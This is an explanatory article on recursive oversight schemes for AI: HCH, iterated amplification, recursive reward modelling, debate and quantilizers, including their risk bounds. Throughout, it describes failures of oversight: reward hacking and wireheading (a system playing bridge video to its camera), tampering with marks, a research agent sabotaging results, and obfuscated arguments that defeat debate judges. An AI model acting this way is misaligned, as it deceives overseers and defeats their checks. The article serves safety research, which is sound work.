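# Hierarchical oversight in recursive quantilization and amplification

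## Why overseers are arranged in levels

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. An overseer is a person or system that evaluates, selects or trains another system. In each proposal, an overseer relies on other overseers, who may rely on still others. Each layer of overseers is a level, and the adjacent level uses its outputs. The proposals belong to a wider field, scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes as the search for ways for weaker but trustworthy systems to supervise stronger ones. The weaker supervisor may be a person, a smaller model or a group of imperfect evaluators.

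### The judge needs help, and the help needs judging

Software companies already face a mild form of the problem. Before a change to a program takes effect, a second programmer normally reads it and approves it or sends it back. AI tools now write such changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of accepted changes per engineer. The company reached that target after ten months, by which time each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes. Automated review had come to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, but this is only partly reassuring because those rates include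 only the faults that somebody noticed.

Adding a machine reviewer does not by itself relieve the human one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. The developers with the worst backlogs may be the ones who turn to AI review, so this result does not prove that the tools are useless. The survey also found a division of labour emerging, with about 71% of respondents agreeing that their own reviewing had moved towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreeing. In interviews, developers who could trust AI review to clear up defects were more comfortable working at that higher level. Their comfort is justified only if the machine reviewer is reliable,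 so someone has to check that it is.

People are also poor judges when they must approve one thing after another. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports a test that Anthropic published about its programming agent, Claude Code. The company was about to replace repeated permission requests with automatic checking as the default for new sessions on most plans. In sessions with 1,053 paid developers, the experimenters swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. By Anthropic's own figures, its automatic checker would have blocked 89% of these commands, though Willison wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. The experimenters could score both the developers and the checker because they had planted the command and knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer when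 the work is beyond the people supervising it.

A single level of overseers may be enough when mistakes come to light. In the method that Overman and Bayati propose, many overseers score each action an AI system might take, and an action's penalty grows as its scores move further from those of a cautious default action. The weight of the penalty rises after a bad outcome and falls after a harmless one, until the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a chosen target. Because the weight is adjusted using observed outcomes, no overseer has to judge another. The case for further levels arises when nobody can observe outcomes reliably, because the overseers' own reliability must then be judged too.

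### Goodhart's law

A value function is a rule that scores candidate outputs. Writing one to define good work and having a machine search for high-scoring outputs would be simpler than arranging overseers in levels, but a measure that tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once someone makes it the target (Goodhart's law).

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher and the originator of recursive quantilization, gives an example in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) in which engineers train a neural network to tell camera footage of successful bridge-building from everything else. They then use its score to drive a construction system. In the training footage, high scores and real bridges go together. But the system can also earn a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. Demski loosely compares this problem to wireheading, in which a system interferes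 with the signal that rewards it. The video trick is an extreme form of Goodhart's law, because the search for high scores leads to exactly those cases where the system scores well without building a bridge.

The engineers can add footage of television sets to the training data, labelled as failures. But they would have to foresee every such trick, and the construction system may keep learning while the network that scores it stays fixed. A better fix is to apply the scoring rule to the system's internal model of the physical world instead of the camera picture. The video then fails because there is no bridge in the modelled world.

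That repair is also flawed, because the rule "a bridge is whatever people labelled as a bridge in this training set" fits the data at least as well as the rule the engineers had in mind. No counterexample can exclude it, since the example would need to carry both labels at once. So Demski considers having people judge the candidate rules directly, for instance by classifying invented scenes from worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. To do that, people need explanations of the system's learned models that they can understand, and producing those is another hard problem. Demski observes that a change of approach can make a whole series of patches unnecessary, but the designers then end up writing new patches at a higher level.

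### The regress of specification

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, turns this experience into a general argument, which a program for grading school essays can illustrate.

The designers might start by writing down a value function that awards marks for spelling, length and citing sources. This gives them a definite rule that anyone can read and criticise, but it leaves out everything they forgot or could not put into words. Demski expects any rule that people can write down to be highly vulnerable to Goodhart's law. Under this one, a long, well-spelled and well-sourced essay could score highly without containing anything of substance.

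The designers could instead have the program learn the value function from thousands of essays that teachers have marked. This relies on people being better at recognising quality than at defining it. In Demski's example, native speakers can usually tell correct grammar from incorrect, while linguists still struggle to state the rules in full. But the designers have not specified how the program should infer standards from marks. If it treats the marks as the definition of quality, then misleading the teacher or tampering with the mark book counts as success. A problem remains even where neither is possible. Demski cites "no-free-lunch" results from Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, which show that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person values, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors. For example, a teacher may give a harsh mark because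 of high standards or only because of hunger.

Armstrong's remedy is to give the learner the right starting assumptions about people. Nobody can write those out completely either, so the designers would have to have the program learn how to learn. Teachers could comment on old marks, noting for example that one was given just before lunch or that another rested on a misreading. The program could then discount bad marks instead of copying them. But training it to interpret marks requires a loss function, the rule that scores a learner's errors. To specify that rule, the designers need to know what a correct interpretation of a mark is, and the teachers' comments are fallible too.

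The same step back can be taken again, to learning how to learn how to learn, and there is no obvious place to stop. Demski claims that each step brings a real gain, because people have approximate rules and useful feedback to offer at every level, but that no step produces a rule that is safe to optimize without restraint. The second claim is easier to accept, given the bridge example. The first is more doubtful at high levels, where few people have practice in saying what makes a judgement about judgements about judgements a good one.

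A permanent supervisor at the top would not end the series, because it would be the only part of the system that nothing could correct. Demski proposes a single learner that learns at all levels at once and applies lessons from one level to another. One such lesson is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, which is a sensible starting rule at every level above the lowest.

### Subquestions and meta-levels

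So far "level" has covered two arrangements that are easy to confuse. If a teacher marking an essay on the Black Death asks a colleague whether the death toll in the second paragraph is right, the colleague is answering part of the task, and the two are on successive levels of subquestion. If the teacher asks whether the marking scheme gives too much weight to spelling, the colleague is judging the marking method, and so is on a meta-level. The answer about the death toll contributes to the verdict on one essay, while the advice about spelling changes the rule that produces the verdicts, and so affects the marks of the whole class.

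Splitting a question repeatedly can produce subquestions small enough for one person to answer. Overman and Bayati describe iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, both proposed in 2018, as breaking hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. Moving up a meta-level does not make questions easier in this way. Judging whether a marking scheme is fair is no easier than judging whether an essay is good, and judging whether the method for revising marking schemes is sound may be harder than either. The regress of specification occurs across these meta-levels, so splitting up the task does not stop it, just as dividing the marking among many careful fact-checkers does not correct a bad marking scheme.

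One system can still handle both subquestions and meta-questions. In the discussion below *Learning Normativity*, Demski notes that a model trained by amplification learns to answer all sorts of questions, including questions about human values and how to learn them. The process built for subquestions can then also answer a meta-question, provided that the person at the top thinks to ask it and uses the answer. Like Demski's own proposal, recursive reward modelling recursively breaks down the problem of specifying a loss function. By Demski's account, though, it does not really take the proposal's learning-to-learn approach or share its aim of a single learner that absorbs information at every level.

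### Chains, trees and their size

The overseers can also be connected in different ways. If the marker consults one colleague, who has first consulted one other, the structure is a chain, in which each component takes input from one component of the previous level. If the marker consults three colleagues, each of whom has first consulted three more people, the structure is a tree, in which each component takes input from several. Depth is the number of levels, and the branching factor is the number of inputs each component takes. Counting the marker, both structures have depth three, but the branching factor is one for the chain and three for the tree.

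A tree of overseers needs far more people than a chain of the same depth. A chain of depth d contains d people, while a tree with branching factor b contains 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹, which equals (bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1) when b is greater than one. With a branching factor of three, a tree contains 13 people at depth three, 121 at depth five, and 29,524 at depth ten. Staffing a tree that large is impractical, so the deep trees in the literature are mostly ideals that a trained model is supposed to approximate.

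A marker who consults one colleague has only her own judgement to tell good advice from bad. If she consults three, she can also compare their answers, though this helps less if all three learned to mark from the same teacher and share that teacher's blind spots. She can also give them different jobs. One might supply the marking scheme while another draws up the shortlist of essays, but then she cannot use one answer to check the other. Both chains and trees can consist of subquestions or of meta-levels, so we cannot tell from a scheme's shape what its levels are for.

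### The main proposals

In iterated amplification (Christiano and colleagues, 2018), a person answers hard questions with a model's help, developers train a new model to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. This process is meant to approach HCH, an idealized person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. In recursive reward modelling (Leike and colleagues, 2018), people train AI assistants that help them evaluate the next, more capable system.

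Demski's proposals start from the quantilizer, a mild optimizer that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a set of outputs presumed safe. In an informal 2018 sketch, further quantilizers choose which outputs to presume safe. The formal model in *Learning Normativity* (November 2020) combines an output and all the inputs of a quantilizer into one object, so that whatever one quantilizer selects can be an input to the next. *Recursive Quantilizers II*, published three weeks later, replaces that object with a question-answering system. It adopts the cycle of amplification and training from Christiano's work, but uses quantilization where Christiano has a person break down the question.

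## Human amplification: question trees, chains and depth

Amplification builds a stronger but slower system from calls to a weaker one. In Christiano's work, the weaker system starts as a person.

### A person who can consult copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best way so far to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though it had plenty of problems.

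The definition refers to itself, so it is easier to build up from the bottom. Let HCH₀ be Hugh answering alone. HCH₁ is Hugh with a machine that answers as HCH₀ would, and HCHₙ is Hugh with a machine that answers as HCHₙ₋₁ would. Christiano's original process has no bottom level, so it corresponds to letting n grow without limit.

The research organisation Ought illustrates such calls with a multiplication problem in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose Hugh at level 2 has to work out 351 × 5,019, and everyone above level 0 asks two subquestions.

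| Person | Question | Subanswers received | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh, level 2 | 351 × 5,019 | 300 × 5,019 = 1,505,700 and 51 × 5,019 = 255,969 | Adds them: 1,761,669 |
| First copy, level 1 | 300 × 5,019 | 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 and 3 × 19 = 57 | Adds them and multiplies by 100: 1,505,700 |
| Second copy, level 1 | 51 × 5,019 | 51 × 5,000 = 255,000 and 51 × 19 = 969 | Adds them: 255,969 |

Four more copies, at level 0, work out the small products unaided. They need not know what the products are for.

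Recombining the answers to subquestions often takes judgment, unlike adding up numbers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how people might compare two designs for a public transit system. The person at the top asks which design is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong. The copy of that person who handles cost asks about construction, maintenance and disruption, and then has to decide how much a cost in thirty years matters compared with a cost today. The system's standard for a good transit network comes from how people choose the subquestions and weigh the answers, not from a formula they give it.

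If everyone above level 0 asks b subquestions, HCHₙ is a tree of depth n + 1. Everyone in it except Hugh answers one call, so there are b + b² + … + bⁿ calls in total, or six in the multiplication example.

In the comments below Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it asked what such a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day of thought each. It would contain 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this is roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also use the pointers described below, but he said that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. The doubt is whether anyone can divide such a problem into pieces that a newcomer can finish in a day, not whether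 the tree has enough labour. Researchers have since tested this kind of division on smaller problems.

The tree also has to stop somewhere. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that if Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, every copy will do the same and nobody will do any work. A commenter called Vaniver answered that Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split the rest into smaller and smaller ones. Kennaway accepted that this could work but thought Hugh would gain only speed, because he could have done all the steps himself. This is right if Hugh has unlimited time and never loses track. No real person can deliberate for that long, and HCH is meant to stand in for such deliberation.

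cousin_it raised a stranger possibility, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy had already received it, every copy would pass it on, and the machine would still be answering exactly as Hugh would. Christiano agreed that HCH has more than one solution when the questions need never come to an end, and that someone would have to do work to rule out the bad ones. Building up from HCH₀ removes this ambiguity, because each level settles the next. It does not protect Hugh from a persuasive falsehood that one of the copies invents along the way.

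### Pointers and strong HCH

Hugh could also get help from a chain. Ought imagines workers who have fifteen minutes each. In a chain, which it calls iteration, each worker receives the original question and the previous worker's partial answer, improves the answer and leaves notes for the next. In recursion, each worker can call several others and give each of them part of a fixed budget of calls. This produces a tree, which becomes HCH when the budget has no limit.

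Both arrangements fail when a worker needs more information than anyone can read in fifteen minutes. For example, a worker couldn't sort a list of a million entries because they couldn't read it all. Ought therefore adds pointers, which are short labels that stand for pieces of data. A worker can open a pointer to see the data, or pass it on unopened. Someone summarising a book might see a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

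With pointers, a chain can in principle solve every problem that a tree can. Ought notes that workers using pointers with either iteration or recursion could carry out any computation, because each could perform one step of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. But a worker who follows the machine's rules at one position on its tape doesn't know what the program is for, and so cannot apply judgement to it. Branching lets designers use fewer levels and give people questions that make sense to them, which matters more for oversight than computational power does.

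In ordinary HCH, or weak HCH, a copy of Hugh answers once and then disappears. In strong HCH, which Christiano described in a separate post, a pointer can also stand for a copy of Hugh, so Hugh can return to the same copy with a further question or send its pointer to somebody else. In Ought's version, these pointers refer to saved states of a copy. If Hugh sends a message to copy @1, he gets back a reply and a pointer, @2, to the copy's state after the exchange. The earlier state @1 remains available, so Hugh can go back and ask it something different. Since nobody can rewind a real person, Ought would have a new worker read the notes up to that point.

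Strong HCH is a tree only in the loose sense that one person can take input from several others. In a strict mathematical tree, every component except the top one has exactly one caller, but if Hugh gives two copies a pointer to the same expert on flight prices, he and both copies can consult that expert. The levels also blur, because a copy far down can hold a pointer to one near the top. There is still no circularity, because each message creates a new state and leaves the old one unchanged, so anyone tracing an answer back through the messages behind it would always reach a starting point.

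Sharing copies saves work. Vaniver observed that in ordinary HCH, copies trying to prove a theorem might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. With a pointer, they could all use one proof, but they would also share any mistake in it, whereas separate attempts might have produced different results and exposed the error. Strong HCH also makes Hugh's role less certain. Once his helpers are more capable than he is, he may do best to keep sending messages to one of them, which would leave him with little to coordinate.

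### Amplify, distil, repeat

Iterated amplification uses a trained model in place of a billion copies of Hugh, which would be impossible to obtain. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for a person H working with a model X. H reads a question and writes a first subquestion, which X answers. H uses that answer to choose the second subquestion and continues until X has answered a fixed number of them. Then H answers the original question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the same operation Amp(M), and defines imitative amplification as repeatedly training the model M to imitate Amp(M). In the full proposal it describes, the person and the model together also inspect the model from time to time during training.

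In its simplest form the procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model X₀ to imitate the person working alone.
2. Amplify: have the person answer questions with help from X₀.
3. Distil: train a faster model, X₁, to give the answers that the person gave with help.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the newest model as the helper.

Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that X₀ answers as HCH₀ would. If Xₙ₋₁ answers as HCHₙ₋₁ would, a person who consults it is by definition HCHₙ, and the model trained on that person's answers matches HCHₙ. So n rounds of amplification and distillation reproduce a tree with n levels below the top. With ten subquestions per question and n equal to nine, the full tree needs 1,111,111,110 calls to answer one question, while the person in the ninth round makes only ten calls to a model. Each of those calls replaces an entire branch, because earlier training has taught the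 model to answer as that branch would.

One puzzle that Christiano and colleagues use shows how quickly a question tree grows. A deck of 64 cards is shuffled the same way each time, and a table shows where each position goes in one shuffle. The question is where a given card ends up after k shuffles. For 63 shuffles, someone can ask where the card is after 31, ask where a card starting from there would be after another 31, and look up the last shuffle in the table. Each of those questions can be split the same way into questions about 15 shuffles, then 7, then 3, and anyone asked about 3 can use the table three times. The tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 people in five levels.

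A trained model never has to go through that tree. It first learns to handle up to three shuffles. The overseer can then use it to handle seven, and further training raises this to 15, 31 and 63. In the experiments, a short program plays the overseer, so they do not test whether people can split up real problems.

Perfect imitation is a very strong assumption, because a model with a fixed amount of computation per answer cannot match every exponentially large tree. Christiano therefore distinguishes HCH from versions that someone could build. If P is a method of prediction, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He notes that HCHᴾ cannot be more capable than P, and suspects that it would be less capable. The 2018 paper also describes only an approximation to an exponentially large team, and only if all goes well. Small imitation errors may also add up from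 round to round.

Nor does the training in the paper have separate rounds. Four processes run at once:

- The person answers some questions with help from X, and the developers record each decision.
- A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions.
- H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
- X learns from the answers that H′ and X produce together.

This saves human effort, since H′ only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, not to solve whole problems. But most of the answers X now learns from come from an imitation of the overseer. The developers also have to keep updating H′, because the answers it receives from X keep changing. The levels remain only as differences in difficulty. At first X answers at random, and the person can handle only the easiest questions. Once X has learned to copy the person's answers, the person can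 use X's answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

For this to work, the training questions must include the kinds of subquestion that people will ask further down. Otherwise, the person will rely on X for answers it hasn't learned to give. Christiano and colleagues argue that the copies don't need to work together very well, because X could still learn from a team of ten that does only 10% better than a single copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no rivalries for a manager to settle. Human organizations succeed despite such rivalries, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for their assumption that a person can coordinate several copies to do better than one. They leave a convincing demonstration on real problems to future work.

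The finished model contains no question tree. Training rewards it only for the right final answer, so it may find a shortcut that handles the problem as a whole. The designers welcome this, because splitting up a problem can be a very inefficient way to solve it, but it also makes the model's answers harder to check. Someone who doubts an answer can have a person split the question again and ask the model about the parts, though the model leaves no record of how it reached those subanswers either.

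### Amplification without a tree

In *All of Liam Donovan's Comments + Replies*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that not every procedure of amplification and distillation approximates HCH. He was replying to Liam Donovan, who had thought that they all did and that their progress could therefore always be described as a tree of a certain depth. Shah said that a procedure that lets a person ask one helper one question approximates a linear HCH, while one that gives the person more and more facts and no helpers does not resemble HCH at all. He added that the standard versions of iterated amplification do aim at HCH. He agreed with Donovan that, given an arbitrarily capable learning system, the model at step x of such a version would be as capable as an HCH tree of depth x, even if nothing inside the model looked like a tree.

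The card puzzle shows that a linear HCH, in which each person may ask only one question, needs more depth than a tree. To follow a card through 63 shuffles, the first person can ask where the card is after 61 and use the table for the last two. The next person asks about 59, and so on down to three. This chain needs 31 people, as many as the tree, and each of them does the same number of steps. But the chain has 31 levels, while the tree has five. If each round of training adds one level, the chain needs about six times as many rounds, and the imitation may be imperfect in each one.

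A chain of questions is enough for some problems. To multiply 351 by 5,019, a person could ask for 175 × 5,019, double the answer and add 5,019. The next person can ask for 87 × 5,019, and so on down to 1 × 5,019, which makes a chain of nine people. One subanswer is enough because the person uses it twice. Other problems need at least two different subanswers. The two halves of the journey in the card puzzle are different questions because they start from different positions, and comparing a transit system's costs with its risks requires an answer about each. In a chain, the person would have to work out one of these answers alone.

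Elsewhere in the same comments, Shah says that "depth" applies only to the standard, tree-based version. This is stricter than necessary, since a linear HCH also has a depth, the length of its chain. Depth is meaningless only when there are no helpers to count. Even then, as Shah says, the process can be recursive, with each trained model used as the starting point for the next, and the result depends on the first model and the quality of the two steps.

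### Recursive reward modelling

Helpers can also assist a person who is judging work instead of producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a user gives feedback on what an AI agent has done. A reward model learns from that feedback to score outcomes, and the agent learns to get high scores. This stops working when the user can no longer tell good outcomes from bad ones. So the user first trains an agent A₁ on tasks that are easy to judge, then has A₁ help judge A₂, and in general has Aₖ₋₁ help judge Aₖ.

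Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would be slow and expensive for the user, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way as the agent that writes it. The scheme relies on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues admit that this isn't true of some tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question, but they think it is true if the user also asks for an explanation.

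The successive agents form a chain because each generation helps judge the next. A single evaluation can form a tree, in which several assistants report on different aspects of the novel and each was trained with help from earlier assistants. Leike and colleagues describe this process as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. The user and the assistants together are the amplified system, and training the next agent on their verdicts takes the place of distillation.

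The assistants' reports are used to evaluate the novel, not to write it. The agent writing the novel can therefore write in a way that neither the user nor the assistants would have thought of. Forgetting a subquestion in a multiplication makes the total wrong, but if the user forgets to check an aspect of the novel, the agent may exploit the omission by changing that aspect in any way that raises its score. Leike and colleagues therefore want the list of aspects to be exhaustive, and suggest that one agent could propose the list while another looks for omissions.

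Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams. The user is involved at every level, training employees, teaching managers how to evaluate and instructing the chief executive. As the hierarchy grows, though, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and has to trust the agents with the rest. Leike and colleagues consider it an important open question whether the agents' mistakes grow with the hierarchy.

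### Debate as a path through a tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI agents by having them debate each other. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, explained how it relates to HCH in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) for his podcast AXRP. Suppose a person asks where to go on holiday. In HCH, separate copies would look into climates, air fares and travel restrictions. In a debate, one agent suggests a destination, and the other objects that the person's passport will not be ready in time. The first replies that an express passport costs less than the more expensive flight to the other agent's choice. The person judges that point and may never hear about the climate, because neither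 agent thought it worth disputing.

The judge therefore sees only one path through an implicit tree of claims. This can be enough because a capable opponent will steer the debate towards a false claim if the tree contains one. If the opponent's best objection fails, the judge has some reason to trust the claims that nobody discussed. In a tree with ten levels and ten branches at each, the judge follows about ten statements instead of a billion. Barnes also found debate easier to study with human volunteers, because a tree of 30 subquestions needs 30 people who do not know the whole context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

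Barnes stresses that a single transcript, which follows one path, proves little about the whole tree unless the losing side was competent enough to raise the relevant criticisms. Even a competent opponent may fail against an obfuscated argument, one so large and tangled that neither side can locate its flaw. Some knowledge may also have no short path leading to it. For example, if an agent defends a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data, the judge cannot check that claim without going through the data.

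Helpers in a question tree also have different incentives from debaters. Christiano and colleagues point out that in iterated amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas a debater answers subquestions while defending a particular answer to the main one. The debater therefore has a stake in the overall result that the helper lacks, and debate relies on the opponent to protect against bias.

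Debaters may have to do a lot of work even when the judge follows only a short path. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original scheme assumes an honest debater can simulate an AI system for a number of steps that grows exponentially. Few honest debaters could do this on a large problem. Their new protocols let the honest side win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

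Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a rough comparison of these structures. Irving and colleagues argue that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check given a proof, by judging answers directly. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* places weak HCH and recursive reward modelling higher, at EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and strong HCH at R, the class of problems a computer can solve at all. These results assume ideal training, so they describe the most that each structure could solve, and a structure that can solve harder problems is not necessarily safer.

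More recent work treats debate as one part of a larger argument for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The case for trusting the agent rests on four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The second claim requires the single path a debate follows to be a good test of the whole tree. The fourth allows for cases where it isn't, but only in settings where no single mistake would be disastrous.

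## One quantilizer: its inputs and its risk bound

Buhl's case for trusting an AI agent applies only where no single mistake would be disastrous. Quantilization limits the chance of a single disastrous output, even if the value function that ranks the outputs is wrong. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilization in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that crashes the stock market because its value function counts only the system's winnings.

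### Choosing at random from the best

A quantilizer has three inputs. The value function V scores candidate outputs. The safe distribution S gives each output a probability, and the designers assume that catastrophic outputs are rare under it. The fraction q sets how selective the quantilizer is. The quantilizer ranks the outputs by V and takes them from the top until their total probability under S reaches q. It then picks one of these outputs at random, in proportion to their probabilities under S.

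Suppose a school wants a plan to raise its reading scores. S describes the plans that head teachers tend to propose, and V predicts the scores each plan would produce.

| Plan | Score under V | Probability under S | Probability when q = 20% | Probability when q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the answer sheets | 99 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Tutor pupils one to one | 80 | 9.9% | 49.5% | 90% |
| Add a daily reading hour | 70 | 30% | 50% | 0% |
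| Buy new textbooks | 50 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Change nothing | 30 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A maximizer would alter the answer sheets every time, while a quantilizer with q = 20% would do so once in 200 times. The quantilizer samples from the top 20% of S, which consists of the first two plans and a third of the reading hour's 30%. This makes the first two plans five times as likely as under S and the reading hour about 1.7 times as likely. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates S. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to the outputs that S includes.

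### Why the risk is at most c/q

Let S(a) be the probability of output a under S, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. If a lies wholly inside the top fraction q, then Q(a) = S(a)/q. Q(a) is smaller than this if a is at the cut-off, and zero if a is below it, so Q(a) ≤ S(a)/q for every output. If the catastrophic outputs have total probability c under S, summing the inequality over them shows that the quantilizer picks one of them with probability at most c/q.

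If c is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1%, the risk is at most 0.0001/0.01, which is 1%. It reaches 1% only if every catastrophic output is in the top 1% of the ranking. If the catastrophic outputs are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at 1 in 10,000, and if they all fall below the cut-off, it is zero. The bound holds in all these cases because the proof requires no assumptions about V. With q fixed at 1%, the bound depends only on c. If c is really 1 in 1,000, the bound rises to 10%, and if c is 1% or more, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

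The same argument applies to any measure of harm that is never negative. As MIRI explains, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of S when q is 10%, and at most 100 times when q is 1%.

MIRI also considers the objection that a system settling for a good enough result might get one by building a maximizer. A quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximizer is rare under S. Such actions seem likely to be rare if S is based on head teachers, but less so if it is based on AI engineers.

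### The sense in which quantilizers are optimal

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more value for the same guarantee. Suppose the designers know only that each output has a hidden cost of zero or more, and that the average cost under S is at most k. If a rule makes some output *a* t times as likely as S does, then in the worst case *a* carries all the hidden cost, which is k/S(*a*). The average cost is then k under S and t × k under the rule. To keep the expected cost within k/q in every case, a rule must therefore make no output more than 1/q times as likely as S does. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within that limit by raising the best outputs to the limit, one after another, until no probability is left.

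The proof also shows why the choice has to be random. In a comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, one reader asked why the system should not always pick the option at the 95th percentile. If that option has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under S, always picking it makes it 10,000 times as likely. Another reader suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles to avoid the suspicious outputs at the top. This band contains 10% of S, so it has the same bound as the top 10%, but its outputs score lower. It would be safer only if catastrophic outputs were concentrated at the very top, which the theorem does not assume.

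The risk bound depends on the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Carey (2019) drops this assumption in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If outputs can have hidden benefits of any size but only limited hidden harms, either plain maximizing or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If harms can also be of any size, only imitation has a guarantee. For example, suppose S consists of two equally likely actions, one with a hidden harm of a million and the other with a hidden benefit of a million. Imitating S does no net harm on average, but if V ranks the harmful action slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks it every time. Ordinary human actions may well be like this if their remote consequences are large and unpredictable.

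Even when hidden costs are never negative, quantilizing may not be worthwhile. The guaranteed result is the average score minus k/q. If k is one point, reducing q from 10% to 1% raises the possible cost from 10 points to 100, so the guaranteed result improves only if the average score rises by more than 90 points. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that quantilizing beats imitation only if some fairly common actions do much better than average.

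Carey's experiments gave mixed results. In three simulated tasks, agents learned from human demonstrations and from a flawed score. One task used 3,835 demonstrations of a hopping robot, and its score rewarded leaning forward instead of travelling. The quantilizers beat the agents trained only to maximize the flawed scores in all three tasks, because those agents raised those scores at the expense of the real task. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 1% did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. Carey points out that the quantilizers were trained networks, which only approximate the distribution in the theorem, so the guarantee may not hold for them.

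### Drawing samples instead of ranking everything

An exact quantilizer needs a ranking of every possible output, which nobody has for essays or computer programs. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes a simple substitute called best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from S, scores them and returns the best.

The method can return an output only if it is among the N draws, so no output becomes more than N times as likely as under S. N therefore replaces 1/q in the risk bound. If c is 1 in 10,000, the chance that 100 draws include a catastrophic output is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or just under 1%. Best-of-100 only approximates a quantilizer with q = 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 draws is in the top 1% of S, in which case the method returns an output that the exact quantilizer never would. If no outputs tie, the result ranks above 99.0% of S on average, compared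 with 99.5% for the exact quantilizer.

A closer approximation is to draw 1,000 outputs and pick one of the best ten at random. An output appears among the draws 1,000 × S(a) times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. So no output can become more than 100 times as likely as it is under S, which is exactly the limit for q = 1%. Drawing more outputs while keeping the same fraction also moves the cut-off closer to the true one.

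Developers already use best-of-N with language models, taking a learned reward model as V. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N can be optimal if N is well chosen and the language model is likely enough to produce good responses, but that it suffers from reward hacking, a form of Goodhart's law, when N is large. The limit on risk also loosens as N grows, so more computation can make the result worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes reward hacking to reward models that are accurate only on typical responses, and proposes lowering the scores of responses whose reward estimates are uncertain. This corrects V, whereas a quantilizer limits the harm that a bad V can do.

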